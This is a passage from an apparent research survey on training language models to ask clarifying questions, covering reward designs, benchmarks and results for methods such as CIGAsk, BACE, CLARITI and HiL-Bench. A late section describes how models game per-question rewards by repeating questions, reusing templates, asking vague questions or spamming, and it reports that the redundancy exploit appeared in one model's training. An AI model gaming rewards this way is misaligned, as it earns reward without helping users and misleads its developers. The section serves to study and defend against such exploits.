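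The models that could choose between asking and answering lost much of the gain. Llama 2 asked on 56% of questions, and its decisions matched the human labels for ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it had asked equally often at random. It was better at recognizing clear questions that it could already answer correctly, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random choice.

### Imitating, contrasting and continuing

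*STaR-GATE* (2024), another early paper, used open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. Its simulated users had different personas, and a model acting as an oracle wrote a good response for each. The assistant was then trained to imitate the questions from conversations that made this response more likely.

Questions can be scored by the likelihood of the expected answer even when a checker can't grade the response, but this can undervalue a question that leads to an equally good response in different words. When Zhang and colleagues ranked questions this way, F1 was 27.2 for Llama 2 and 31.5 for Gemma, compared with 32.8 and 33.9 when they checked whether the final answer matched. Imitation trains only on successful conversations, so it doesn't directly discourage the questions that failed.

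ACT, or action-based contrastive self-training (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), trains on wrong choices as well as right ones. It builds DPO pairs that contrast asking with answering at the same point in a conversation, using data in which only some turns need a question. On a turn that needs one, "Which year?" would be the preferred response and "73,260" the rejected one. On a clear turn, the answer would be preferred over the question, which teaches the model when not to ask. The method depends on labels for which turns are ambiguous, so the labeling problems in its datasets affect the training.

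CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates several ways a conversation could continue after a candidate reply, then rewards the reply according to how those continuations turn out. Averaging over continuations reduces the effect of one lucky ending but requires simulating more conversations. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the reward combines task performance with efficiency and engagement, and the tests included writing tasks with real users. Rewarding engagement could favor questions that people enjoy but don't need, so a higher total reward doesn't show that a model asks at the right times.

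### Telling the model what a question costs

The right amount of asking differs between users. Someone who is driving may prefer a question to a long list of answers, and someone at a desk may want the list. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, therefore put the cost of a question into the model's prompt and trained it to adapt. The reward for a conversation is

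$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha n - \beta w$$

Accuracy is measured as word overlap with the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model loses α points for each of its *n* clarifying questions and β points for each of the *w* words in its final answer. It can answer directly, list answers for several readings, or ask one question and then do either. Under the value-of-information rule, asking is worthwhile when it raises expected accuracy by more than α points.

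In *self-play*, one copy of a model plays the user and another plays the assistant. Berant and colleagues generated 192 conversations per request, varying the costs and the intended reading of the request. For each pair of costs, they averaged the reward of each sequence of actions over all the readings and picked the sequence with the highest average. They then trained the assistant on the highest-scoring conversation that followed this sequence for each reading.

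This averaging keeps lucky guesses out of the training data. In the carryforward case, answering for 2019 would score 100 with one user and 0 with the other, or 50 on average before the penalty for words. Asking and then answering correctly would score 100 − α with both, so at α = 20 the training examples would all contain the question. But the method weights every reading equally, so it can still reward asking about a reading that hardly anyone means.

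The trained model was Gemma 2 9B. The table compares how often it asked clarifying questions on AmbigQA with how often two newer models did when given only a prompt explaining the costs.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, but it gave so many long lists of answers that its average reward on ambiguous questions was −19.9, compared with +6.6 for the trained Gemma. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate (30.6 against 19.9) because it had more knowledge. The trained Gemma also adjusted smoothly to penalties that weren't used in its training.

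A clarifying question helps more when the model can use the reply. Before training, making Gemma ask about every ambiguous question raised its accuracy on AmbigQA only from 14.3 to 16.3, because it often didn't know the answer under any reading. On PACIFIC, where it was given the financial document, accuracy rose from 52.3 to 62.7. With a penalty of 2 for asking, always asking would therefore barely break even on AmbigQA but clearly gain points on PACIFIC. With a penalty of 20, it would lose points on both.

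The trained model was less good at choosing which requests to ask about. Averaged over all costs, it asked about 40% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 26% of the clear ones. When the cost rose from 0 to 20, about half of its changes in whether to ask were correct (49% on AmbigQA and 58% on PACIFIC). Someone also has to choose α, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring it from a user's behavior to later research.

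### One score for every turn

An outcome reward measures how a conversation ended but not which turns helped. Suppose a model asks which year the user means, then asks whether to round the amount, and then answers correctly. GRPO gives every token in the conversation the same advantage, so it reinforces both questions. Only a comparison with conversations that skipped the rounding question could show that it was unnecessary, and those conversations would score the same unless the reward penalized questions.

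As with single-turn rewards, the model can't learn to ask questions if none of the sampled conversations contains one. Before fine-tuning, Su and Healey's Llama asked questions 0.3% of the time. At that rate, only about one in 42 groups of eight conversations would contain a question. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by first training their models on example questions, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents* required its assistant to ask a set number of questions in every training conversation.

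UserRL applies reinforcement learning to whole conversations with simulated users, in tasks such as travel planning and puzzles, and studies how different rewards for task success affect the assistant. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents* notes that its check with real people had only five participants and was vulnerable to data leakage.

Another approach, used in ArCHer, is to train a critic to estimate at each turn how much reward is still to come. If the estimate rises after a question and the user's reply, the question probably helped.

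### A shopping test with a known number of questions

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) compared these kinds of training on shopping conversations from the SIMMC 2.1 dataset. A customer says something like "What size is that jacket?" and the model has to work out which object the customer means. It sees the conversation so far and a list of candidates with their brands, prices, ratings, sizes and positions. At each turn it can name an object or ask about one property, and a scripted customer always replies truthfully.

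The model earns 1 point for naming the right object and loses 1 for naming the wrong one. Each question subtracts 0.1 points, and the model can ask at most three. If two candidates remain, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then naming the right one scores 0.9. The model should therefore almost always ask when in doubt.

A program that is given the right object counts the questions each conversation needs by repeatedly asking about the property that best splits the remaining candidates. Of the 2,483 test conversations, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one and 184 need two. The other 48 need at least three or can't be settled with the available properties.

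The untrained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was told to act as a shopping assistant and respond to the customer. It asked a question in 51.9% of the conversations that needed none and didn't ask any in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 78.2%, below the 79.2% it reached when told never to ask.

The 51.9% overstates how often the model asked for unnecessary clarification, because the scoring counted any reply that ended in a question mark, and most of these were offers, such as adding an item to the cart. On a separate development set, 234 of the 368 first replies counted as questions were offers or follow-ups of this kind, and only 6 asked which object the customer meant. The model's main error was to assume an object and continue with the sale.

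Khebour and Krishnaswamy then fine-tuned the model to imitate the program's choices. Few of the real training conversations need more than one question, so they created 18,600 more by changing the list of candidates and the object the customer meant in ambiguous conversations. GRPO, ArCHer and their own method, BACE, all started from this fine-tuned model and made one pass over about 11,000 real conversations. The table gives the average of five runs for these three methods.

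| Method | Reward | Correct object | Right number of questions, two needed | Right number, three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 78.2% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.938 | 99.0% | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 98.3% | 70.2% | 35.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 97.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 99.2% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

The fine-tuned model generated a question in every ambiguous conversation and in none of the clear ones. This distinction is easy to make because the list in a clear conversation contains only one object, so the length of the list is enough to determine whether a question is needed. After 150 training conversations, the model already made the distinction almost perfectly. It is harder to keep asking questions until one candidate remains.

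GRPO made the model worse at that. In one of the five runs, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training conversations. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the conversations that needed two or more, and its reward was 0.881. In a typical mistake by the GRPO and ArCHer models, the request was about a grey jacket and there were eight candidates. The model asked about the brand, which left five, and then about the side of the scene, which left two. It then guessed wrong.

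The way GRPO assigns credit may explain the missing second question. Suppose two candidates remain after one question, and four sampled conversations continue from there. One guesses correctly and scores 0.9, one guesses wrongly and scores −1.1, and two ask again and score 0.8 each. The correct guess has an advantage of about +0.66, compared with about +0.54 for each conversation that asks again. Guessing is still worse on average, because the wrong guess has an advantage of −1.73. But fewer than one training conversation in ten needs a second question, so a run of lucky guesses could push the model toward stopping early. Once the model no longer asks again, GRPO has no conversations with a second question to compare the guesses with.

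The problem may be more serious than the test results suggest. Khebour and Krishnaswamy write that the model trained with GRPO kept asking in every run, but on the development set they report that it failed to ask in 20% of ambiguous conversations on average, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points over the five runs. Those figures would result if the model never asked in one run and always asked in the other four.

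ArCHer's critic didn't prevent early answers either. When the model asked the wrong number of questions in the longer conversations, it usually asked one too few. ArCHer's five runs were more alike than GRPO's. The model was still improving at the end of training, so more data might have helped.

BACE leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and trains only a chooser. At every turn, the fine-tuned model writes one question and one answer, and the chooser estimates the reward that each would lead to and picks the one with the higher estimate. A program tracks which candidates the customer's replies have ruled out, and the chooser receives this record as input. Before reinforcement learning, Khebour and Krishnaswamy took 150 conversations and continued them twice from each turn, once by answering and once by asking first. Comparing the two outcomes directly measures how much asking helped at that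 point. With GRPO, this must be estimated from conversations that may differ in several other ways.

BACE's advantage over simple imitation is small. It asked the right number of questions in about 8 more of the 48 longest conversations and in about 7 fewer of the 184 that needed two. It also took over 18 hours of computing on one GPU, compared with about 3.5 for GRPO. More than 99% of its decisions followed the rule of asking while more than one candidate remained. A developer could have written that rule by hand once a program was tracking the candidates. Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that having a list of the possible readings makes the decision easier, and most real requests don't come with one.

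One clear advantage of BACE is that it learns from the outcome and doesn't need the program's choices. When its writer was a weaker model, fine-tuned only on real conversations, 2,000 conversations of reinforcement learning raised the reward from 0.908 to 0.945. Shorter training was less reliable. After one run of about 300 conversations, the model failed to ask a clarifying question in 22% of the ambiguous development conversations.

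### Learning when to stop

A model that learns from successful conversations may use the wrong cue, such as the length of the conversation, to decide when it has asked enough. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with pairs of conversations that differ in a single exchange. The conversations were simulated doctor-patient interviews, and a separate model attempted a diagnosis after every reply.

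They looked for an exchange that raised the success rate of the diagnosis by at least 50%, and labeled the conversation "terminate" at that point. They then replaced that exchange with another question and reply that left the success rate below 30%, and labeled the new version "continue". Both versions are equally long, so the model has to base its decision on what the patient said. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each decision, and they trained a small Qwen model on the explanations and labels together.

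In example conversations, a model trained on ordinary samples became more likely to stop as the interview went on, whatever the patient had said. A model trained on the paired examples became much more likely to stop right after the decisive reply. On 102 test conversations, the original model made the right decision 57% of the time, and a model trained on the pairs without explanations did so 85% of the time. Adding the explanations lowered this to 66%, although Liu and colleagues found that the explanations improved diagnostic success overall. Further reinforcement learning tended to make the interviews longer.

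CaRT trains only the decision to stop and leaves the questions to another model. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents* trains the questions but not the decision to stop. It started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details, and had Qwen3-8B ask a simulated user about them before writing a description for an image generator. The reward was the share of hidden details that the final description contained. During training, the assistant had exactly as many questions as there were hidden details, unless the simulated user lost patience first.

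With a patient user and that number of questions, the share of recovered details rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. When the assistant couldn't ask any questions, the share was 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so it had learned to ask better questions and not just to guess typical details.

The training also helped when the assistant worked with people. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to recreate a photograph with either the trained assistant or the original one, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, they answered 2.8 questions per round instead of 4.9, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images slightly closer to the photograph. Its questions were about 21 words longer, so people read and wrote more in total. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, which makes questions easier to answer than when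 someone is still working out what they want.

The trained assistants did worse when they had to decide for themselves when to stop asking questions. With patient simulated users, they asked between 1.9 and 4.8 fewer questions than there were hidden details. Across patient and impatient users, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with the fixed number of questions. They had never been trained to make this decision, and the comparison is demanding because with the fixed number they knew how much was missing. Training the decision with the same reward could make an assistant ask too many questions, since the reward does not penalize asking until the limit is reached.

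## Rewarding each question directly

With an outcome reward, a useful question and a pointless one in the same conversation get the same score. A *per-question reward* scores each clarifying question separately, so training can reinforce the useful ones and discourage the pointless ones. CIGAsk scores a question by how much the user's reply helps a model predict the right answer. The training run on HiL-Bench checks each question against the list of gaps in the task, and CLARITI uses a judge model that compares questions with the complete version of a bug report.

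### How CIGAsk scores a question

Li and colleagues score a question with a frozen reference model, which stays the same throughout training. They compare the real conversation with a version that leaves out the user's reply. If y* is the correct answer, h the conversation up to and including reply u, and h∖u the same conversation without it, the *counterfactual information gain* is

$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h \setminus u)$$

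If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?", the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 0.4 without the user's reply and 0.8 with the reply "as of December 31, 2019". The gain is log 2, or about 0.69. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only restates the query, the probability stays at 0.4 and the gain is zero. Both versions of the conversation include the clarifying question, so the model gets no reward for writing a likely answer into the question.

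Li and colleagues limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiply it by 0.3. A question therefore earns between −0.15 and 0.6, and this score affects no other part of the conversation.

The gain teaches a model how to ask, but not when. Training compares a question's score only with the scores of other questions about the same query. If just one of the five sampled conversations contains a question, its score equals the average and its advantage from the gain is zero. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus at the end of the conversation. It depends on whether the dataset labels the query as ambiguous and whether the model asked at least one question:

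| Query | Model asked | Model didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The rest of the reward is an F1 score from 0 to 1, which measures the final answer's word overlap with the correct answer.

### When the bonus favors asking

Let *p* be the probability that a query is ambiguous, given everything the model can tell about it. By the bonus alone, asking earns 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) on average and not asking earns −0.3*p*. Asking is better when

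$$0.3p - 0.3(1-p) > -0.3p \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With a symmetric bonus, the model would also earn 0.3 for not asking about a clear query. Not asking would then be worth 0.3(1 − *p*) − 0.3*p*, and asking would be better only when *p* is above 1/2. Withholding the reward for correctly not asking makes asking worthwhile at a lower *p*. A model that follows the one-third rule could ask up to two-thirds of its questions about clear queries and still earn at least as much from the bonus as it would by never asking.

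GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this effect. All responses in a group answer the same query and so share its label. If the bonus is the only part of the reward that varies within a group, a difference of 0.3 between asking and not asking produces the same advantages as a difference of 0.6, and the threshold is 1/2 under either bonus. In most groups answer quality also varies, so the effective threshold probably lies between 1/3 and 1/2.

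### What CIGAsk learned

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on PACIFIC. They first fine-tuned it on about 1,300 example conversations, but it still never asked a question. Prompting the original model to choose between asking and answering didn't work well either, as it asked questions about 41% of the clear queries and only 33% of the ambiguous ones.

The table shows the results after reinforcement learning on 1,952 queries, and what happened when Li and colleagues removed or changed parts of the reward.

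| Reward | F1, all queries | F1, where it asked | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| No bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| No information gain | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither (outcome reward only) | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Gain scored by the model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking, and the information gain makes the questions more useful. The information gain mattered more in a 3-billion-parameter version. Without it, that model asked about as often, but its F1 after asking fell almost to zero. The last row supports using a frozen model to score the questions. When the model in training scored its own questions, the scores shifted with every update and the average reward barely improved.

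The bonus also made the questions better formed. Without it, about twice as many questions failed, mostly because the model wrote a plausible answer along with the question or restated the query without asking anything.

Asking about 26.0% of clear queries can produce many unnecessary questions because clear queries are much more common than ambiguous ones. If 16% of queries are ambiguous, as in PACIFIC's training data, 1,000 queries include 160 ambiguous and 840 clear ones. The model would ask about 140 of the ambiguous queries and 218 of the clear ones, so 61% of its questions would be unnecessary. That share is just under the two-thirds limit for the one-third rule, but this doesn't prove that the rule caused it.

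Other models asked far fewer unnecessary questions with the same reward. Gemma 2 9B asked clarifying questions on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones. At the same mixture of ambiguous and clear queries, 17% of its questions would be unnecessary, compared with about 25% for Zephyr 7B. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences could be due to the models or to chance.

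Choosing a bonus of 0.3 may also make the main result look a little too good. With a bonus of 0.1 or 0.5, F1 was about 0.70. Li and colleagues cite this comparison as their reason for choosing 0.3, but they ran it on the same 1,952 queries they used for the main result.

The simulated user also had to be reliable, because a good question that gets a wrong reply earns little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model hardly changed the results, but F1 fell to 0.677 with a 3-billion-parameter one. In a check of eight ambiguous queries, the smaller model's reply matched the user's intent only once. When asked which period the user meant, for example, it answered "Fiscal Year 2019", although the user wanted the change from the first to the second quarter.

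To check for side effects, Li and colleagues tested the trained model on 500 factual questions from each of two datasets it hadn't trained on. When required to answer directly, it had an F1 of 56.2 on TriviaQA, up from 54.0 for the original model, and 25.9 on NQ-Open, up from 25.1, so the training didn't damage its ability to answer simple questions. When allowed to ask clarifying questions, it did so for about 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions, even less often than on NQ-Open. For example, when a user asked who won the Oscar for best director "this month", it responded, "Which year are you asking about?"

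The model couldn't ask clarifying questions when its accuracy was measured, so the scores don't show how needless questions would affect a real exchange. They also don't show whether the model became worse at mathematics or programming, because both datasets consist of short factual questions.

### Paying for questions that hit a gap

Each HiL-Bench task comes with a list of its gaps, so a program can reward a question for matching one. Trinh and colleagues give the model 0.3 for each question that targets an unresolved gap and subtract 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or asks again about a resolved gap. At the end of the task, they add the share of gaps the model has found. They did not train directly on Ask-F1 because a single score at the end of a long task gives little guidance about individual questions.

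If a question has probability *q* of being relevant, it earns more than zero on average from the step reward when

$$0.3q - 0.1(1-q) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 0.25$$

The final share lowers this threshold. In a task with four gaps, each new gap found adds another 0.25, so a relevant question earns 0.55 and asking raises the expected reward when *q* is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. At 15%, a model would ask six or seven questions for every gap it found. In the benchmark's first results, the share of relevant questions ranged from 26% to 57% across models, so this reward would encourage all of them to ask more.

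Even so, asking indiscriminately loses points. The table compares the reward with Ask-F1 for a task with five gaps.

| Behavior | Step rewards | Share of gaps | Total reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions, 4 gaps found | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 80% |
| 1 question, 1 gap found | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 questions, 4 gaps found | −3.4 | 0.8 | −2.6 | 14.5% |

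Ask-F1 and the training reward rank the last two rows in opposite order. Asking 50 questions scores higher than asking none under Ask-F1, but much lower under the training reward.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B separately on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. They updated only a small set of added weights, which saves memory. In both domains, the trained model found more gaps, asked a higher proportion of relevant questions and passed more tasks. They plot these gains but don't give figures in the text. With 30 test tasks, each additional task passed raises the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points, so a small gain would be weak evidence of improvement.

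The reward didn't depend on passing the task, so the higher pass rate supports the idea that better questions lead to better work, at least on tasks that can't be solved without them.

The model trained on SQL tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. But it may have learned only a simpler habit of asking a few specific questions on every task, which would help in both domains because every task in both sets has several gaps. Testing the model on tasks with no gaps would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model with the simpler habit would still ask questions.

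### Questions that users can answer

Ordinary bug reports don't come with a list of the information they lack. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore studied which questions help with bug reports and used the results to build the reward for CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that writes all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. They considered rewarding the model for the agent's success, but scoring each set of questions would then require a complete repair attempt of up to 30 steps.

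They had GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano write questions about shortened versions of issues from SWE-bench Verified. A question counts as answerable if the original issue contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could copy or observe, such as "Share the stack trace," rather than the program's internal workings, such as "What is the middleware execution order?" As the models asked more questions, a smaller share were answerable and the agent's success leveled off.

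The reward has four parts, each between 0 and 1:

1. *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the shortened report doesn't already answer.
2. *Diversity* is the share that don't resemble each other or recent questions about other issues.
3. *Answerability* is the share that the original report answers.
4. *Relevance* is the average weight of the questions, based on the kind of information they ask for.

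The final reward is the average of the four stage scores. If more than half of the questions are redundant, the later stages score zero, and the diversity stage has the same cutoff. Without the first stage, a model could raise its answerability score by asking about things the user had already written, since the original report contains those answers too.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested CLARITI on 250 shortened issues. The coding agent was the same in every row of the table.

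| Source of the questions | Issues resolved | Questions per issue | Answerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 36.9% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37.3% |
| CLARITI, supervised fine-tuning only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38.2% |
| CLARITI without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34.1% |
| CLARITI without the relevance stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39.0% |
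| Complete report, no questions | 41.6% | – | – |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5 and resolved about as many issues, leading by only three of the 250. Its questions closed three-quarters of the gap between the shortened and complete reports. GPT-5 was not penalized for asking, and its prompt called only for "a limited number" of questions, so it might have managed with fewer if told that each one would count against it.

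Only about a third of CLARITI's questions could be answered from the original report, leaving users with roughly two questions per issue that they might not be able to answer. But real users may know more than they wrote down, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the report is only a stand-in for what users know.

Removing the answerability stage almost eliminated the benefit of asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute this to unanswerable questions, which they say clutter the agent's context and harm its work. The 12.4-point drop is probably too large to be chance, but their explanation doesn't fit the other results well. GPT-5 asked about 3.2 unanswerable questions per issue, roughly twice as many as the model without the answerability stage, yet the agent did far better with GPT-5's questions. The stage may also have improved the questions in ways the answerable share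 doesn't capture.

In one example, a bug report describes unwanted spaces in a PDF made with Sphinx, a documentation tool. CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a reproducible example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces in an intermediate file were explicit or came from the typesetting program's own spacing, which a typical user wouldn't know. CLARITI's questions are easier to answer, but the requests for a reproducible example and software versions would suit almost any bug report, so the diversity stage hadn't eliminated general-purpose questions.

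### Which information is missing most often

The relevance weights come from a separate experiment on which kinds of information matter. Vijayvargiya and colleagues sorted the contents of bug reports into six categories and removed one to three of them from each report. Across 700 shortened reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then fitted statistical models that predict success from the categories present, and calculated *Shapley values*, which measure how much each category contributes to a prediction on average. Error information, such as an error message, had the highest value, 0.183. The value was 0.098 for implementation details and 0.057 for expected behavior, meaning what the program should do instead.

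They argue that the weights are needed because the information users omit most often isn't the most useful, so a model trained on the natural mix of gaps would ask too much about less useful things. But the paper is inconsistent about what users omit most often. Its table of 112 real underspecified issues lists error information as missing from 65% and expected behavior from 33%, while the text twice reverses these figures.

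The argument holds if the text is right, because the category missing most often then has a fairly low value. If the table is right, error information is both the most useful category and the one missing most often, so most of the supposed mismatch disappears. The five sample annotations in the appendix list expected behavior as missing four times and error information three times, but five are too few to show whether the text or the table is right. A count of the gaps in the training data would be more relevant than either set of figures, because that data came from other software projects and a language model created the gaps.

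The ranking of the categories is also uncertain. Its confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues call it an indicative trend. They report that their statistical models predicted success with over 80% accuracy, compared with 52% for always choosing the more common outcome. But the agent failed on 76% of the 700 reports, so always predicting failure should have been right 76% of the time.

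The paper also lists two sets of weights. One is proportional to the Shapley values and gives expected behavior 31% as much weight as error information. The other gives it 58% as much. Applying the second set to the published mix of questions yields about 0.57 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for CLARITI. These are close to the reported relevance scores of 0.580 and 0.622, so the paper probably used the second set for scoring.

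Training with the weights changed the model's questions. CLARITI asked about error information in 26.4% of its questions, compared with 10.2% for GPT-5. Without the relevance stage, the agent resolved 32.0% of issues instead of 36.8%. With 250 issues, this difference could be due to chance, so the benefit of the weights is plausible but not established.

### Other ways to score a question

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* uses a reward similar to CIGAsk's, but for agents that use tools. A separate model, the clarifier, reads the conversation after each tool call and either asks the user a question or stays silent. The reward compares how likely a written description of the user's goal is before and after the exchange:

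$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P_\theta(G^* \mid x, Q, A) - \log P_\theta(G^* \mid x)\Big]$$

Here G* is the goal, L its length in tokens, x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the reply. Asking no question earns a reward of zero. Unlike CIGAsk, this method scores questions with the model being trained, and its baseline leaves out the question as well as the reply. A model could therefore earn some reward just by restating helpful facts in its question.

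The paper tested a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on τ-Bench, in which an agent serves retail and airline customers. The clarifier was trained only on retail tasks.

| Clarifier | Success, retail | Success, airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the likelihood after the reply only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
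| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

Ratings from a judge worked as well as information gain on retail tasks, but not on the unfamiliar airline tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the three-point improvement over no clarifier is small, even averaged over three runs. In tests with five different agents, the method raised success by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps per task on average.

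The fourth row is hard to interpret. All the questions in a training group follow the same conversation, so they all share the same likelihood before the question. Subtracting it changes every reward by the same amount, which cancels out when training subtracts the group average. The two versions should therefore have learned much the same thing, unless they scored silence differently. Some of the five-to-seven-point difference between them on airline tasks and overall may be variation between training runs.

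*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits a turn when the user's feedback measurably changes what the agent is likely to do next. This signal doesn't require a stored answer, but a misleading reply can also change what the agent does, so the signal alone can't show that the change was an improvement.

Other methods have a judge rate the wording of the question. According to Li and colleagues, AskBench (2026) trains with rubrics (lists of criteria for a good response) and needs a separate rubric for each example. Separate rubrics let the judge check for the specific missing detail but require much more annotation.

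*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same criteria for every conversation, including relevance, clarity and specificity. It adds a reward for the correct format, giving full marks only to a response that contains both reasoning and a clarifying question. On bookings from the MultiWOZ dataset, this training raised Qwen2.5 7B's success rate from 25.6% to 46.2% and shortened conversations from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Preference training with DPO did about as well, with 45.7% and 5.9 turns, so the per-question reward wasn't essential to the gain.

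### How a model can exploit the reward

A per-question reward only approximates what developers want, and a model can earn it without helping the user. The table lists the main ways this can happen and the defenses against them.

| Exploit | Example | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what the user already said | The report mentions exit code 1, and the model asks for the exit code | CLARITI's non-redundancy stage, or an information-gain reward |
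| Reusing a template | The model asks every user for software versions and steps to reproduce the bug | CLARITI's diversity stage |
| Relying on a generous user | "Could you provide more context?" | A simulated user that reveals details only when asked for them |
| Question spam | The model asks 50 questions to find four gaps | HiL-Bench's penalty of 0.1 per irrelevant question |

The first exploit appeared in CLARITI's training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model often asked about details already in the report, and most of its early attempts in reinforcement learning failed the non-redundancy stage. Information gain also discourages such questions, because a reply that repeats something from the conversation should hardly change the likelihood of the right answer, so the question gets almost no reward.

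Templates are harder to eliminate. A question about software versions isn't redundant if the user hasn't mentioned them, and most users can answer it. CLARITI's judge compares new questions with only the last two stored sets, so a model that rotated among several templates could avoid the penalty. The diversity stage can also penalize a good question. Rao and Daumé used "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" as their example of a useful question, and it would still be useful if the previous user had needed it too.

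Information gain can't prevent the third exploit, because a vague question would score highly if the reply revealed the whole goal. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification* therefore made its simulated user stricter than the standard one in τ-Bench.

The defenses against spam differ in how they affect the number of gaps a model tries to fill. CIGAsk limits a conversation to three questions and gives the same bonus for one question as for three. CLARITI's reward consists of averages, so useless questions lower it, but one excellent question scores as high as five. This may partly explain why CLARITI asks so few. Of the three, only HiL-Bench explicitly rewards the model for finding all the gaps.

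SpeakRL has no penalty for unnecessary questions, and Acikgoz and colleagues warn that this could lead to long or repetitive ones. The questions did get longer during training. They consider the longer questions richer, but a model would also write longer questions if the judge simply gave them higher scores. The shorter conversations suggest that unnecessary questions weren't a problem on MultiWOZ, although the training and test data came from the same part of that dataset.

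None of these defenses ensures that a model asks no questions about clear tasks. Among the three main designs, only CIGAsk was tested on clear queries, and its Qwen model asked questions about a quarter of them. HiL-Bench has no complete tasks, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested CLARITI only on shortened reports. On one of these reports, CLARITI asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer. CLARITI's reward should also discourage questions about a complete report, since they would be redundant or unanswerable, but this hasn't been tested.

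The rewards also depend on information that developers don't have for most real requests. CIGAsk requires the correct answer and an ambiguity label, HiL-Bench requires a list of gaps, and CLARITI requires the complete report. Errors in that information carry over into training. For example, CIGAsk's bonus would favor a needless question by 0.6 points on each AmbigNQ query that Lee and colleagues relabeled as unambiguous. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the labels with an estimate based on how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. Such an estimate would have to separate ambiguity from the model not knowing the answer, as in Zhang and Choi's experiments.

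The trained models were small, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models may already ask well-worded questions and mainly need training on when to ask. If so, the bonus or the penalty for irrelevant questions would matter more than the information gain, as the comparison between CIGAsk's 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions suggests.

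## Answering with the assumption stated

Even for a model that is good at asking questions, it is sometimes better to answer and state the assumption. The user may be away, or may find it easier to correct an answer than to reply to a question. The model can then write "73,260, assuming you mean the end of 2019", and the user can correct the assumption if it is wrong.

Let *p* be the probability that the model picks the reading the user meant, *n* the probability that the user notices a wrong pick, and *k* the value lost in correcting it. If a right answer is worth 1 and an uncorrected wrong answer 0, answering at once is worth

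$$V = p + (1-p)\,n\,(1-k)$$

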